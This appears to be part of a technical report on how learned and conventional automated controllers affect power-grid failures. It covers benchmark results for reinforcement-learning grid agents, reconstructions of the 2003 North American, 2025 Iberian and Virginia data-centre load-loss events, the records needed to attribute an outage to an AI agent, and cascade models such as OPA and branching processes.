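The evidence that learning reduces safety margins is mixed. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with European grid operators, found that successful agents tended to keep more spare capacity on the lines. The benchmark's scoring rewarded spare capacity, so this result is partly expected. More worryingly, agents trained with explicit safety constraints overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without them. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. An operator therefore can't assume that a controller will respect a limit just because it was trained with that limit.

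### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

A controller trained mostly on an intact grid learns which actions work there. When a storm disables a line, the same action may send power towards another line already close to its limit. If that line overloads, protective relays disconnect it, which leaves the grid even less like the training data and makes the next action more likely to be wrong too.

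Most of the evidence comes from *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of contests held between 2019 and 2023, and from the simulator behind it, which the French grid operator RTE developed. Every five simulated minutes, an agent can switch lines, change how equipment connects inside a substation and, in later contests, adjust generation. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and the run ends if any customer or generator loses its connection. Changing the connections, called topology switching, is attractive because it redirects power at almost no cost, but there are far too many possible layouts for a person to search.

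*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) examines how agents that optimise a grid's layout fail. The researchers ran 1,662 week-long scenarios on a grid with 118 substations, each one ten times with three controllers. The first controller never acted, the second used reinforcement learning with some fixed rules, and the third added a search for good overall layouts. The runs produced 39,635 failures, which the researchers sorted statistically into five clusters of similar cases.

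| | No action | Learning agent | Learning agent with layout search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, out of 16,620 | 16,474 (99%) | 11,695 (70%) | 11,466 (69%) |
| *Share of failures in each cluster* | | | |
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generator output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

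The clusters describe the state of the grid just before each failure, so they don't establish that the agents' own switching caused most of their failures. Even the controller that never acted has 1,573 failures in the changed-topology cluster. Runs in that cluster also lasted longest, with a median of 496 steps, or about 41 hours. An agent that keeps a grid running by changing its topology will usually have a changed topology when the grid fails.

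About a tenth of the failures, 4,057, came from a single line that the simulated opponent often attacked. No available action could save the grid after an attack on that line, so these failures were due to a flaw in the test, not in the agents.

Lehna and colleagues also trained models to predict grid failures. The best model predicted whether the grid would fail within 25 minutes with 87% accuracy, or 82% when it also had to classify the failure as 5, 15 or 25 minutes away. The 87% accuracy was the same on a separate set of scenarios. However, half of the test cases were failures, a far higher share than a real control room would see. If one state in 1,000 came before a failure and the model misclassified 13% of safe states, it would raise about 130 false alarms for each state that did come before a failure. The model was also least certain about the failures furthest ahead, and its average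 predicted probability of survival was still 38% for states 25 minutes before a failure.

Newer agents can keep the smallest test grid running almost all the time. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used a method modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. Their best agent kept a 14-substation grid running for an average of 98.4% of a 28-day period, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. A basic learning agent called DQN kept it running for only 1.1%, much worse than doing nothing. A simple reward for survival gave the best result, while a reward combining several goals cut average survival to 56% of the period.

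Larger grids are much harder for learning agents to manage. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods on grids with 36 and 118 substations, where the agents survived for 1–15% of a month. Adding simple rules from human operators, such as leaving the grid alone when no line is heavily loaded, raised this to 10–29%. On the 14-substation grid, the best combination reached 99%. The researchers limited training to 48 hours and used general-purpose algorithms, so specialised agents could do better. Still, success on a small grid is poor evidence that an agent can manage a large one.

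Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested the effect of an unexpected fault more directly. A plain learned controller lasted on average 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions but only 50 after a forced line outage. With a filter that rejected dangerous actions, it lasted 158. The drop is large, but each average covers only 20 or 30 runs. The plain controller also survived all 200 steps on a larger grid that it had not been trained on, which is some evidence against the claim that such controllers are brittle.

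*PFΔ* (2025) offers better support for the general point. It tested learned models that calculate power flows but don't control anything. Models trained only on an intact grid generally did poorly when one or two components were missing. Training on cases with one missing component improved their results both for those cases and for cases with two missing. The weakness therefore looks at least partly fixable, as long as the people who train a model anticipate the right faults. Al-Refai and colleagues list the lack of safety guarantees under changed conditions as a gap in all four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems.

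### Failures that AI control prevents

The same experiments are the best evidence for AI control. In Lehna and colleagues' runs, the learning agents survived about 30% of the weeks, compared with less than 1% for taking no action. Failures in the disconnected-lines cluster, which are the overloads that can turn into cascades, fell by about 85%. The organisers' review of the 2020 contest, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), argued that the agents could find flexibility in a grid that human operators would miss. The winning team, from the technology company Baidu, had no background in power systems.

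All of these results compare AI with doing nothing, which no real control room does. A fairer comparison would be with trained operators or conventional software, and there the advantage of learning is less clear. In the 2022 contest, a learning system came first, but the agents in second and third place used no learning. They simulated a list of possible actions and picked the best. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best agents failed in more than 30% of the contest's test scenarios. The organisers intended the agents to assist human operators rather than control the grid fully autonomously, and that still seems the right use for agents with this record.

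### Which mechanisms need a learning system

Learning can make the first four mechanisms harder to detect. An engineer can look up a 50.2 hertz setting in a manual, but a trained controller may act as if it had such a threshold even though the number isn't written anywhere. If thousands of devices run copies of that controller, only a test of how they behave together will reveal the threshold. Even so, an assessment that starts with AI is likely to overlook the larger and simpler fleets. It therefore makes sense to check every automated device for the first four mechanisms and add the last check where a system has learned its behaviour.

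| Mechanism | Simplest system that can cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many devices follow one price | Fixed rules | The ratio of demand slope to supply slope, now and with the expected number of new devices |
| Devices switch together | A timer | The most load that can start or stop within seconds, across all brands |
| Shared shut-off setting | A protection relay | The total capacity that disconnects at each frequency or voltage |
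| Lost safety margin | A solver without an N-1 limit | The load on each remaining line after the loss of any one component |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A learned controller | Performance after faults that were absent from training, on a grid of realistic size |

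## Learning from real power-grid failures

Investigators have reconstructed four large grid failures in enough detail to establish which automatic systems acted and in what order. Two were blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. In the other two, in Virginia in 2024 and 2026, data centres suddenly stopped drawing power and the grid recovered. Conventional automation played a part in all four, so they help test whether a large failure requires AI.

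### North America, 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power that afternoon. The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. A joint US–Canadian task force later established the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, with no warning to the control room |
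| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line at 44% of its rating touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line, at 88%, does the same |
| 15:41 | A third follows, at 93% |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects because of overload, and the cascade starts to spread beyond Ohio |
| 16:10–16:13 | Lines and power stations disconnect across the north-east |

The alarm software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program try to change the same data at almost the same moment. The software stalled, unprocessed alarms piled up, and within 40 minutes the main server and its backup had failed. The operators did not know they had lost their alarms, so they went on believing the grid was healthy even after neighbouring control rooms phoned to report problems. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have caught the problems they missed, but an engineer there had repaired the software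 that estimates the state of the grid and forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

The trigger was overgrown trees, which disconnected the first three lines. The alarm software was a failed defence in the classification used earlier, and its failure delayed the operators' response. They had an hour between losing the first line and the fourth, and the task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted some 61,800 megawatts.

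The software was also ordinary code that did not choose actions or learn, so the event is not evidence about how AI behaves. It is relevant to AI tools that report only exceptions, such as the agents that review outage requests in California. When such a tool raises no alarm, either the grid is fine or the tool has stopped working, and control room operators need another way to tell which.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

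The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first major one caused by voltage that was too high. The two mainland grids lost all their demand, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it, while lightly loaded lines can supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that each region therefore needs its own equipment to control voltage.

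Spain relied on conventional power stations to control voltage. Its wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When one of these plants cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

The sequence comes from Bialek and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the investigators' own briefing:

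| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second, because of the controls of a renewable plant |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation develops between Iberia and eastern Europe |
| By 12:32 | Operators have reconnected lines and cut exports, which calms the oscillations but raises voltage |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, smaller ones lose 208, and net demand on local networks rises by 317 |
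| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe and lose every link to their neighbours |

Starting in Granada, each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection systems then disconnected them as well.

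An operator watching the main network would have had little warning, because its voltage stayed below the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, 21 seconds after plants began disconnecting. Albustami and Taha (2025) report in *The Iberian Blackout* that the high-voltage side of the transformer at Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts. Many protection systems measured voltage elsewhere, either inside plants or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, and some had thresholds below what the rules required.

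The defences were too slow or designed for a different problem. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling voltage down, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the operator had asked for. Automatic equipment then cut off customers to support the falling frequency. This reduced the load on the lines and pushed voltage up further, although Bialek notes that preventing these disconnections would not have saved the grid.

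Portugal requires wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt to help control voltage, and none of its generation had disconnected by 12:33:18. Spain's grid operator had already asked for a similar rule and was waiting for the regulator to approve it, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

#### The part played by schedules and prices

Plants following their schedules contributed to the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes the reduction in renewable output after 12:32:00 to plants complying with scheduled dispatch. The grid operator adds that solar plants can change output within seconds when market prices move, faster than the grid's regulation can respond. ENTSO-E's investigators also found that some plants changed output so fast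 that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that their recommendations include smoothing such changes, such as solar cuts after negative prices.

The 500 megawatts were about half of the changes in the first minute and about a sixth of the roughly 3,000 megawatts of changes before the final collapse. They affected reactive power less than the first big disconnection, at Granada, which removed 165 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it produces, so Albustami and Taha estimate that losing the 500 megawatts removed about 100 megavars of absorption.

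These figures do not isolate the effect of prices. Some of the 500 megawatts may have had other causes, and some of the 208 megawatts from smaller plants may also have been a response to prices, because investigators could not establish why those plants reduced output or disconnected. Frequency also jumped by about 0.05 hertz at 12:30. EPRI (2025), a US power research institute, thought this might be an effect of the market interval, but deliberate output cuts or disconnections could also explain it.

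Cost minimisation may have contributed in another way. Red Eléctrica says that when operators cut exports to calm the oscillations, the balancing process treated Spain as a single point and accepted the cheapest offers to reduce output. Most came from solar plants in the south. Their power had to cross much of the country to reach France, so cutting it reduced the load on many lines and raised voltage over a wide area. Taking voltage into account might have led to a different selection.

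Red Eléctrica has an interest in this argument because in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against it and the large power companies. Two of those companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for *EPRI's Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation (2026)*, which puts more emphasis on poor voltage control but also lists market-driven dispatch among the causes. This point is more credible because parties with opposing interests agree on it.

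Still, schedule-following seems to have been a modest disturbance to a grid that had very little ability to withstand one. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the investigators' simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

ENTSO-E does not list an AI system among the causes. Trading software that had learned from past prices may have produced some of the schedules, but a plant at a fixed power factor would have affected voltage in the same way if a person had typed in the schedule. The event supports the earlier concern that many devices following one price can be dangerous because they act quickly and share settings. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to an attack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

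### Virginia, 10 July 2024

Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres, and their equipment is unusually sensitive to voltage. A data centre protects its computers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch to batteries within a fraction of a cycle when voltage drops. Diesel generators take over if the problem lasts. The computers keep running throughout, but the grid suddenly loses a large amount of demand.

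On the evening of 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protection systems disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, which is normal practice because many faults last only a moment. This one had not cleared, so the grid had six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

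About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid, and none of it was disconnected by the utility's equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, traced most of the sustained loss to equipment on the customers' side that counted the dips. Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, summarises its findings in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The process worked like this:

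1. Voltage drops, and the UPS moves the computers to battery power.
2. Voltage recovers, and the UPS prepares to return to the grid. In one traditional design it waits for a second of stable voltage and then takes about ten seconds to resume its full load.
3. A controller adds the dip to its count.
4. On the third dip within a minute, the controller treats the grid as unreliable and keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

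About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip and stayed disconnected for hours. If evenly spaced, the six faults would have been about 16 seconds apart, putting the third half a minute after the first. Had the faults been more than 30 seconds apart, three dips would never have fallen within the same minute. Neither the reclosing sequence nor the counter was faulty, but the people who chose them had not coordinated the two. Many sites also used the same counting rule, much as German solar inverters once shared a shut-off frequency.

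With so much demand gone, frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 7% above normal. Operators switched off nine capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, within seven minutes to bring voltage down, according to a presentation by Dominion, the local utility, at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). No wider outage followed.

As in the earlier lightning-strike example, AI's only possible role here was as a large consumer of electricity. Dominion found that some sites stayed connected throughout, regardless of their distance from the fault, which suggests that whether a site disconnects depends heavily on design choices.

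### Virginia, 22 July 2026

Two years later the same region produced a larger version. At 07:56, part of a conductor came loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Protection systems cleared the fault, and each failed attempt to reconnect the line, within two or three cycles. The data centres left in two waves:

| Time | Event |
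|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Its two ends try again and fail |
| 07:56:33 | The first wave, 2,970 megawatts, moves to backup power |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The final attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | The second wave, 1,099 megawatts, leaves |

This timeline is Dominion's and comes from the slides published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. Grid frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when 30 were allowed. Customers returned their load to the grid within half an hour.

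Published figures for the loss range from about 3,000 to more than 4,000 megawatts, partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 MW | A rounded figure, used by Henry and in early news reports |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across all of PJM, from 07:55:40 to 07:56:45 |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's area, between readings at 07:56 and 07:57 |
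| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

Henry's *Large Load Risk*, an article from the Texas reliability organisation Texas RE, gives the lowest figure. It is close to the size of the first wave, though that may be a coincidence. The sum of the waves may be too high if some sites had returned to the grid before the second wave left it. PJM's rounded total of 3,800 megawatts is the best single figure.

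PJM's and Dominion's timings are harder to reconcile. PJM measured demand down by 3,779 megawatts at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. Different clocks or averaging periods could explain this, but the order of events matters for identifying what caused the second wave. According to PJM, the first wave pushed voltage up, and the high voltage caused more data centres to disconnect. In that case the grid went through one round of a feedback loop with a gain of about 0.37 (1,099 divided by 2,970), well below the level at which a disturbance grows. But the second wave came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so another voltage dip might have caused it. Dominion's preliminary conclusion is that load disconnected during the reconnection attempts. If the dips were responsible, the ratio of the two waves does not measure loop gain.

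The first wave also left the grid only after several dips. That would fit equipment that counts dips, but the preliminary findings do not establish that the equipment did so. Dominion expected to finish a formal analysis of the line failure in September. NERC's two published incident reviews of such losses, which Henry mentions, cover earlier events in Virginia and Texas.

As in 2024, the evidence suggests that protection settings caused the disconnection, and there is no sign that an AI agent chose to disconnect anything. The event shows how quickly the exposure has grown. PJM had losses of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025, and this one was two and a half times as large. NERC issued an alert about such loads in May 2026, and ride-through rules are in preparation.

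### Similar events in Texas

The Texas grid operator ERCOT keeps a record of faults after which large customers dropped off the grid. The number of these faults has climbed since 2023 with no sign of improvement, according to NERC findings that Savalia summarises. ERCOT's list, presented at the NERC conference in February 2026, is especially useful for separating AI from other kinds of computing. Three events involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors, one involved oil and gas sites and cryptocurrency mines, and the rest involved only cryptocurrency mines.

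Mining computers repeat a fixed calculation and need no AI. Like the data centres in Virginia, they disconnect because their electronics and protection settings tolerate very little disturbance. Someone who assessed only AI data centres would have missed every event on that list.

### Whether AI has caused a confirmed outage

None of these investigations confirmed that a learning system controlling grid equipment caused an outage. The closest cases involved the alarm program in Ohio and the plant controls behind the first oscillation in Spain. The alarm program was conventional software, and nothing published indicates that the plant controls had learned their behaviour.

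These four large events leave out many other outages, and a small failure at one utility might never reach the public record. They are also weak evidence that learning systems are safe, because so few of these systems control transmission equipment. If one did cause a failure, investigators might not be able to tell, because a mistaken command from an AI agent would come from an authorised account and could look like any other command. An intruder, as in the attacks on Ukraine's grid, may at least leave traces of a break-in.

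The Iberian investigation ran into this difficulty even with conventional equipment. Owners of several plants told the investigators that they had no fault recordings, so the cause of those disconnections remains unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes passages explaining that many clocks were not synchronised closely enough to put the events in order. According to EPRI's review, the public reports had not documented which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed, so bad advice from one of those tools might not have appeared in the record.

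### Records needed to attribute a failure to an AI agent

Attribution requires evidence that the agent acted, that its action had an effect, and that a simpler controller or a person would have done better. The following records would cover most of that:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each command, the account that sent it and the equipment's response | Did the agent act, and did the equipment obey? |
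| The data the agent received, with the age of each measurement | Was the decision reasonable given what it knew? |
| The model version, instructions, objective and limits in force | Can investigators run the same agent again? |
| Advice shown to staff, with their approvals and overrides | Did a person make the final decision? |
| Voltage and current at the site's connection to the grid | Did the disturbance start before or after the command? |
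| A snapshot of the whole grid just before the event | What would another controller have done? |

The clocks that timestamp these records need to agree to within about a millisecond. Several disconnections in Spain happened within one second, and the shortest dip in Virginia lasted 42 milliseconds, so a meter that takes one reading a second could miss it. Meter location also matters, as Dominion found when measurements at its substations could not distinguish one data centre's behaviour from another's. It had installed detailed meters at the connection points of 51 sites.

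If an LLM agent made the decision, investigators should also save its sampling settings, its tool calls and the contents of its memory at the time. The agent may give different answers to the same input, so they should rerun the decision many times to see how often the harmful action recurs. Its written reasoning is worth keeping, but a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its choice, so rerunning the decision with one input changed gives better evidence.

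The logs should be stored on a separate system from the agent. In Ohio in 2003, the same software handled alarms and event logging, so when it failed, the control room lost its warnings and part of its record of the afternoon.

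## Modelling how failures spread through a grid

A cascade model simulates thousands of paths a blackout could take, while an investigation reconstructs only the one that occurred. Researchers can use the simulations to estimate how often a small fault would grow into a large one and to test whether an AI controller makes that more or less likely.

### From one failed line to a blackout

Most cascade models follow the same steps:

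1. Choose a network and give every line a limit.
2. Calculate how much power each line carries.
3. Remove a line, power station or substation.
4. Calculate the flows again.
5. Disconnect lines that are now over their limits.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no line is over its limit, then add up the demand that has lost power.

The network may be a published test case, such as the standard grids with 39, 118 or 300 nodes, or a utility's own planning data. The flows usually come from the DC approximation, which simplifies the equations for alternating current by assuming that voltage is the same everywhere and that lines lose no power. For each node i:

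Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ

Pᵢ is generation minus demand at node i. θᵢ is the phase angle of the voltage there, or how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the others. Xᵢⱼ is the reactance of the line between nodes i and j, or how strongly the line opposes alternating current. Power flows from larger angles to smaller ones. Because the equations are linear, a computer can solve them quickly even for thousands of nodes.

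Suppose a power station at A supplies a town at B, which uses 30 megawatts, and a city at C, which uses 90. A line joins each pair of places, and all three lines have the same reactance and a limit of 100 megawatts. If X is 1 and θ is 0 at C, the equations give a θ of 70 at A and 20 at B. Line A–C therefore carries 70 megawatts, A–B carries 50 and B–C carries 20. If a storm disconnects A–C, all 120 megawatts have to flow through A–B, putting that line 20% over its limit. It disconnects too, and the town and the city both lose power. If an operator or a controller had cut 20 megawatts of demand in time, the other 100 would still be supplied.

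A line slightly over its limit may stay connected for a while, so step 5 needs a rule for when it disconnects. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) uses a model in which a heavy overload disconnects a line after about five seconds, and a worse one does so sooner. If the failures split the grid into islands, the generators on each island first adjust their output by up to 10%. If that leaves too much generation, the smallest generators shut down, and if it leaves too little, the model cuts demand.

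Other models use probabilities. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the chance of an outage rise along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as a line's loading increases, and sets the parameter that controls the curve's steepness to 0.05. If this is the width of a standard logistic curve with its midpoint at the line's rating, a line at 95% of its rating would fail 27% of the time and one at 110% would fail 88% of the time. A steeper curve would produce different cascades on the same grid.

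### Grids that drift towards their limits

These steps treat the grid as fixed. The OPA model, named after the research groups at Oak Ridge, PSERC and Alaska that built it, adds years of growth and construction. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, set out its rules for each simulated day:

- Demand grows by 0.005%, or about 1.8% a year, with random daily variation.
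- Lines that overloaded in a blackout gain 1–10% in capacity.
- Power stations expand when spare generation falls below a threshold.
- A few lines fail at random. A solver then dispatches power within the remaining limits, lines at their limits may fail, and the solver runs again until the failures stop.

Growing demand increases the load on a grid's lines, and upgrades made after blackouts relieve it. When the grid is lightly loaded, it has few blackouts and gets few upgrades, so demand catches up. Blackouts then become more frequent, and the upgrades that follow relieve the grid again. In a simulation reported in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007), the average line loading settled at about 70%.

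That equilibrium is close to a critical point, a loading beyond which the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger. In a simpler model of 1,000 identical components, the critical point was at an average loading of 80%. At an average loading of 90%, a small disturbance made all 1,000 components fail in 80% of cases. Dobson and colleagues also report a critical point in the University of Manchester's more detailed model, which uses AC equations to represent a 1,000-node European grid.

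Dobson and colleagues describe a test in OPA that imitated more effective grid operation by preventing overloads from causing outages whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small cascades became rarer, but large ones were more common once the grid had settled into its new equilibrium. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and makes a huge fire more likely.

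A learned controller that clears small overloads would do much the same job. Whether it would have the same side effect depends on how the grid's owners decide what to build. In OPA, a line gains capacity only after it overloads in a blackout, so preventing small blackouts also prevents upgrades. Real planners also build to satisfy the N-1 criterion, which should weaken the effect. A utility that bought the controller to postpone new lines would come closest to OPA's conditions.

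It is less certain that real grids drift to a critical point at all. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned the theory because the gaps between North American blackouts did not fit an exponential distribution and the number of blackouts varied with the season. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, replied that the gaps do fit random triggers whose frequency changes slowly over the years, and that the timing of triggers is separate from how the grid responds to them. This answers the objection but is not evidence for the theory, and *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) still described the statistical evidence as insufficient. OPA took about 20,000 simulated days, or 55 years, to reach its equilibrium, and its creators said it was arguable whether a real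 grid ever does.

### Estimating how far failures propagate

A branching process counts the failures in a cascade without tracking the routes it takes. Each failure leads to a random number of failures in the next stage, with an average of r. This r is the loop gain from the petrol example, so when it is below 1, a cascade that starts with one failure has a mean total of 1/(1 − r) failures.

A single cascade can be much larger than the mean. Dobson and colleagues give the probability of exactly n failures near the critical point as roughly proportional to n^(−1.5) · e^(−n/n₀), where n₀ = 1/(r − 1 − ln r). This probability falls slowly as n increases to about n₀, and much faster after that.

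| r | Mean total failures | n₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 |

When r is 0.9, about one in 60 initial failures grows into a cascade of 100 or more failures. When r is 0.5, fewer than one in a billion do.

Estimating r takes little more than the time of each outage. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power*, used ten years of records from a North American utility, with 8,864 automatic line outages. They started a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour and a new stage after any gap of more than a minute. Dividing the outages in each stage by those in the stage before gives r for that stage:

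| Stage | Outages | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |
| 5 and later | 651 | about 0.75 |

Over all stages, r averages 0.29, so an initial outage leads to about 1.4 outages in total. The average is low mainly because most cascades stop immediately. Once a cascade reaches the later stages, each outage leads to about four in total (1/(1 − 0.75)). A branching process with these rising values of r closely matched the number of outages in real cascades. Dobson and Carreras also calculated that lowering r at an early stage prevents more long cascades than lowering it at a later one, which favours controllers that act soon after the first outage.

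Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation in an Electric Power System*, found a similar average for a smaller grid. Of the 396 outages they studied on about 200 lines, 100 came after the initial stage, which puts r at about 0.25. However, they had to leave out large events with about 260 more outages because the records lacked times, and including those events might have raised the estimate.

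Counting only line outages may also make a grid look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counted lost demand and isolated nodes as well, and found that a simulated 118-node grid was closer to its critical point than line outages alone indicated.

These estimates measure how outages cluster in time, and outages can cluster without one causing the next. A storm can bring down several lines within an hour even if none of them affects the others. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) found that 3.7% of cascades during storms reached ten or more stages, compared with 0.4% at other times. Anyone who uses r to judge an AI controller therefore has to compare periods with similar weather.

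According to Dobson, about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied had 6,687 in 14 years, so the comparison would also need about two years of records after a controller was installed, and more to detect a small change.

### Why average blackout size is misleading

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts happen much more often than they would if failures were independent. In the North American records from 1984 to 2006 that Carreras and colleagues analysed, the chance that a blackout exceeds size x falls roughly as:

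P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α), with α close to 1

When the size of a blackout doubles, its likelihood therefore falls by only about half. On the western grid, 1,000 blackouts would take about 200 years. About 243 of them would cut off more than 1,000 megawatts. Of these, about 45 would exceed 5,000 megawatts and 18 would exceed 10,000. The formula fits the eastern grid's megawatt figures less well, which the researchers attribute to too few large blackouts. Dobson and colleagues list similar patterns in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

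Large blackouts can therefore account for most of the risk, even though they are rare. Carreras and colleagues defined risk as probability times cost and compared western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts with those between 100 and 1,000. If cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, the larger blackouts account for more than twice as much risk as the smaller ones. If cost rises faster than that, because larger blackouts also last longer, they account for about 12 times as much.

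A heavy tail also makes averages unreliable. The western grid has about five blackouts above 100 megawatts a year, with a mean size of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of about 4,500. The average for a single year comes within 500 megawatts of the true mean only 15% of the time. Comparing average blackout size in the year before and the year after installing an AI controller would therefore be almost useless for judging the controller's effect.

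### Models based only on the shape of the network

Some models leave out electrical flows and use only the pattern of connections, or topology. The best known is by Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). They assume that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, so a node's load L is the number of shortest paths through it. Its capacity is:

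C = (1 + α)L

Here α is the spare capacity, not the α used for blackout sizes. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too. On a 4,941-node map of the western US grid, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes left less than half of the network connected, even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed. Removing a random node did not cause a large cascade.

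A related family of models couples two networks. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the version that Buldyrev and colleagues published in 2010. Each power node might depend on a communication node for control, and each communication node on a power node for electricity. A random failure in one network disables the nodes that depend on it in the other, which disables more nodes in the first, and so on. A coupled pair can collapse abruptly, whereas a single network falls apart gradually as it loses nodes.

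*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) presents Italy's 2003 blackout as an example of this process. But the threat to a real network may be more local. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) reports that, in a coupled model, Italy's network was robust to total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable. AI control can add to this kind of coupling because a controller may need data links that themselves need power.

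Topological models can mislead because electricity does not follow the shortest path. In the example with places A, B and C, shortest paths would put 90 megawatts on A–C, 30 on A–B and none on B–C, but the actual flows are 70, 50 and 20. Hines and colleagues tested how much this matters using 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a 300-node test case. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared two topological measures with the blackout sizes their DC cascade model predicted.

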